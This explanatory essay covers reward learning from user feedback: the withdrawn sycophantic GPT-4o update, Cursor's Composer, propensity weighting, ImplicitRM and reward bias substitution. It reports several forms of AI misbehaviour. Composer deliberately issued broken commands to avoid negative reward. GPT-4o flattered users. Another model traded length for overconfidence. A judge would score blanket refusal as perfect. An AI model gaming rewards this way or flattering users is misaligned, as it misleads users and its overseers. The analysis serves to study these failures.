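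### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

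The GPT‑4o update had introduced an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

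None of this proves that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs reward. It also published no figures on which answers users rated. Flattered users may have clicked more often than others, which would have distorted the reward. But users in general may like agreement, in which case the reward would have been just as sycophantic if everyone had clicked.

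The case is stronger evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. The results were good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. If training on thumbs ratings rewards a fault, a trial that relies on the same kind of ratings is unlikely to expose it.

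### Coding tools that learn from their users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the developers of the coding tool Cursor train its agent, Composer, on users' reactions. They collect reactions to the current version, turn them into rewards and can release an improved version about every five hours. In one comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

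A kept edit is ambiguous, since a user may keep code because it is good or because they never read it. Composer's developers had a different problem, which was that the agent could influence whether it got feedback at all. At first, they discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to deliberately issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

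Suppose a successful attempt earns 1, a failed one earns −1 and a discarded one counts as 0. If the chance of success is s, an honest attempt is worth

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

which is below zero whenever s is less than a half. On every such task, the agent does better to break the command. The developers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward. The problem takes a different form when annotators mark finished recordings, because the recorded agent can't change what they will see. But a new agent trained on their marks could still learn to do things that annotators tend not to mark.

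Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents work for hours without supervision. They also expect it to become clearer, since users will judge complete results rather than single edits. Judging complete results would bring back the credit-assignment problem.

### Weighting each label by its chance of being given

Researchers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have long had to learn from people who rate only what they choose to. Their standard correction is inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to labels that were unlikely to exist. In the form that Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *Debiased Recommendation Beyond the Positive Propensity Assumption*, the loss over N events is

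(1/N) × (o1e1/p1 + o2e2/p2 + … + oNeN/pN)

where e is the model's error on an event, o is 1 if the event received a label and 0 if it didn't, and p is the event's propensity, the probability that it receives one. An event enters the sum with probability p and a weight of 1/p, so its average contribution is p × e/p = e. With correct propensities, the loss therefore averages out to what it would have been if every event had a label.

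In a hypothetical example, owners of household robots can give a thumbs up or thumbs down whenever they like. They respond half of the times a robot drops something, but only one in twenty times it detours around a fragile object.

| | Drops | Detours |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Events owners approve of | 200 | 900 |
| Propensity | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Thumbs up received | 100 | 45 |
| Thumbs down received | 400 | 5 |
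| Weight of each thumb | 2 | 20 |
| Weighted thumbs up | 200 | 900 |
| Weighted thumbs down | 800 | 100 |

Of the 550 labels, 500 concern drops, so a reward model trained without weights would learn mainly about drops. Weighting makes both kinds of event count equally. A flexible model with plenty of data might not need the weights, since the raw ratings already show 20% approval for drops and 90% for detours.

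Propensity matters much more if the product has only a positive button and the developer treats silence as zero, as Meta did. Drops would then have an approval rate of 10% and detours 4.5%, so the reward model would rank drops above detours. Dividing each rate by its propensity restores the correct figures of 20% for drops and 90% for detours.

The correction adds noise. If owners respond independently, chance alone would typically move the corrected approval rate by about 2 percentage points for drops and 13 for detours. At a propensity of 0.001, a single accidental click would count as a thousand events.

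### Two methods for language models

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies this weighting to clicks, copies and upvotes on a language model's answers, and also corrects for mistaken labels. The paper reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a model responds to harmful requests.

Copies are harder to correct than thumbs because there is no negative version. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it and had no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

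copy = liked × acted

where each is 1 or 0. Their method, ImplicitRM, uses one network to estimate the chance that a user liked an answer and another to estimate the chance that the user would act. From these, it calculates how likely each uncopied answer is to have been liked anyway, and trains both networks again on the result.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of rated answers. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain ratings of quality, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains ratings of harmfulness. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained (R², where 1 is perfect).

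| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Silence counts as dislike, with propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Using weights alone helped little, and on HelpSteer it made this measure worse. Weights can't fix a dataset in which liked answers are still labeled as disliked.

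These figures are weaker evidence about real users than they seem, because the missing feedback was simulated. All three collections have a rating for every answer, so the researchers had to decide which ratings to hide. In their simulation, users always acted on answers they liked and acted half the time on answers they disliked. This difference changed none of the labels, because a disliked answer never produces a copy. Liked answers went uncopied only because the researchers then hid some of their ratings, apparently at random. The main results therefore don't seem to test the pattern that motivated the method, in which people copy factual answers but rarely copy conversation. Methods that assume every liked answer is equally likely to be copied came fairly close to ImplicitRM, with 0.28 on HelpSteer and 0.75 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

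The simulated users in the safety experiments were also unusual in that they "liked" whatever the harm ratings favoured, so recovering their preferences more accurately also made the model safer. A language model trained with ImplicitRM scored 0.93 on HarmBench, while one trained by counting silence as dislike scored 0.84. Meta's real users gave few hearts to refusals, and Han and colleagues found that the heart reward and safety were negatively correlated. A perfect correction for silence would recover what users like, which may be less safe than what expert raters prefer.

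### What no weight can recover

If no owner ever responds to a detour, its propensity is zero, o is always 0, and detours drop out of the loss. In the robot example, the weighted total would contain 200 approvals among 2,000 events, or 10%, when the true figure is 55%. Xiao and colleagues prove that the size of the error equals the whole contribution of the events that never get a label. Doubly robust estimation, a more elaborate method, fills the gaps with a second model's predictions, but the result is then off by as much as those predictions are.

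Their own solution assumes that similar events deserve similar scores. If a labelled event has an approval rate r and lies at a distance d from the unlabelled one in the model's internal representation, the missing rate must be between r − Ld and r + Ld, where L limits how quickly approval can change with distance. For one common type of recommender, they derive an L of about 0.35. With that value, a labelled event with 80% approval at a distance of 0.5 would put the missing rate between 62% and 98%. At a distance of 2, the range would be 9% to 100%, which gives almost no information. If the labelled event closest to a careful detour is ordinary walking, the model may score the detour about the same as walking.

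Propensities can also depend on the judgement the developer is trying to learn. Suppose users like 800 of 1,000 similar answers, and respond to 1% of the ones they like and 10% of the ones they dislike. They give 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so only 29% of the feedback is positive. A network that takes only the answers as input will estimate a propensity of 2.8% for all of them. Every thumb then gets the same weight, so the corrected figure is still 29%.

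CausalRM observes that people respond more to answers they feel strongly about, but a weight based on the answer's text can correct for this only as far as the text predicts the feeling. ImplicitRM's proof assumes that, for a given answer, whether a user acts is independent of whether they liked it. It also assumes that the estimated probabilities of liking and acting are correct, but these can't be determined from copies alone. A copying rate of 4.5% could mean that 90% of users like an answer and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 90% of those copy it. Swapping the two networks' estimates of liking and acting would therefore fit the data equally well.

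Collecting more volunteered feedback won't settle this. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* recommends targeted interventions because observational data has inherent limits. For instance, a developer could ask for a rating after one in every thousand answers, chosen at random. The developer would then know the exact probability that a user was asked. People who ignore the request would still be missing from the data, so it would have to be hard to skip or come with a payment.

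### When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can work as intended and still make the trained model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, May 2026) describes this problem. A reward model usually has several biases, and an agent that can no longer gain reward by exploiting one may exploit another.

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question, and its reward model wrongly adds 2 points for length and 1.5 for a confident tone. A long, cautious answer gets 2 extra points, a short, confident one gets 1.5, and a short, cautious one gets none. Training favours the long answer. If the developer removes the bonus for length, training favours the confident answer, although the bonus for confidence hasn't changed.

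Lamparth and colleagues produced this effect in a small Llama model by subtracting points for every hundred tokens (short pieces of text) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions without multiple-choice options. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

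The usual way to check a correction is to apply the new reward model to a fixed collection of answers. The researchers prove that this test can't distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The collection doesn't show which answers a model will produce after it trains on the new reward. The researchers recommend examining those answers too, and measuring several traits such as length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it worked.

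The proof concerns corrections that target a single trait, so it doesn't directly cover propensity weights, but they could plausibly have a similar side effect. If each thumbs-up for a detour counts twenty times, a robot may start walking around vases that were never in its way. Checking the reward model against old recordings would not reveal this. The ImplicitRM experiments went beyond checking the reward model and trained language models on the corrected reward, but they measured only safety. The judge gave full marks for refusing a harmful request, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have received a perfect score.
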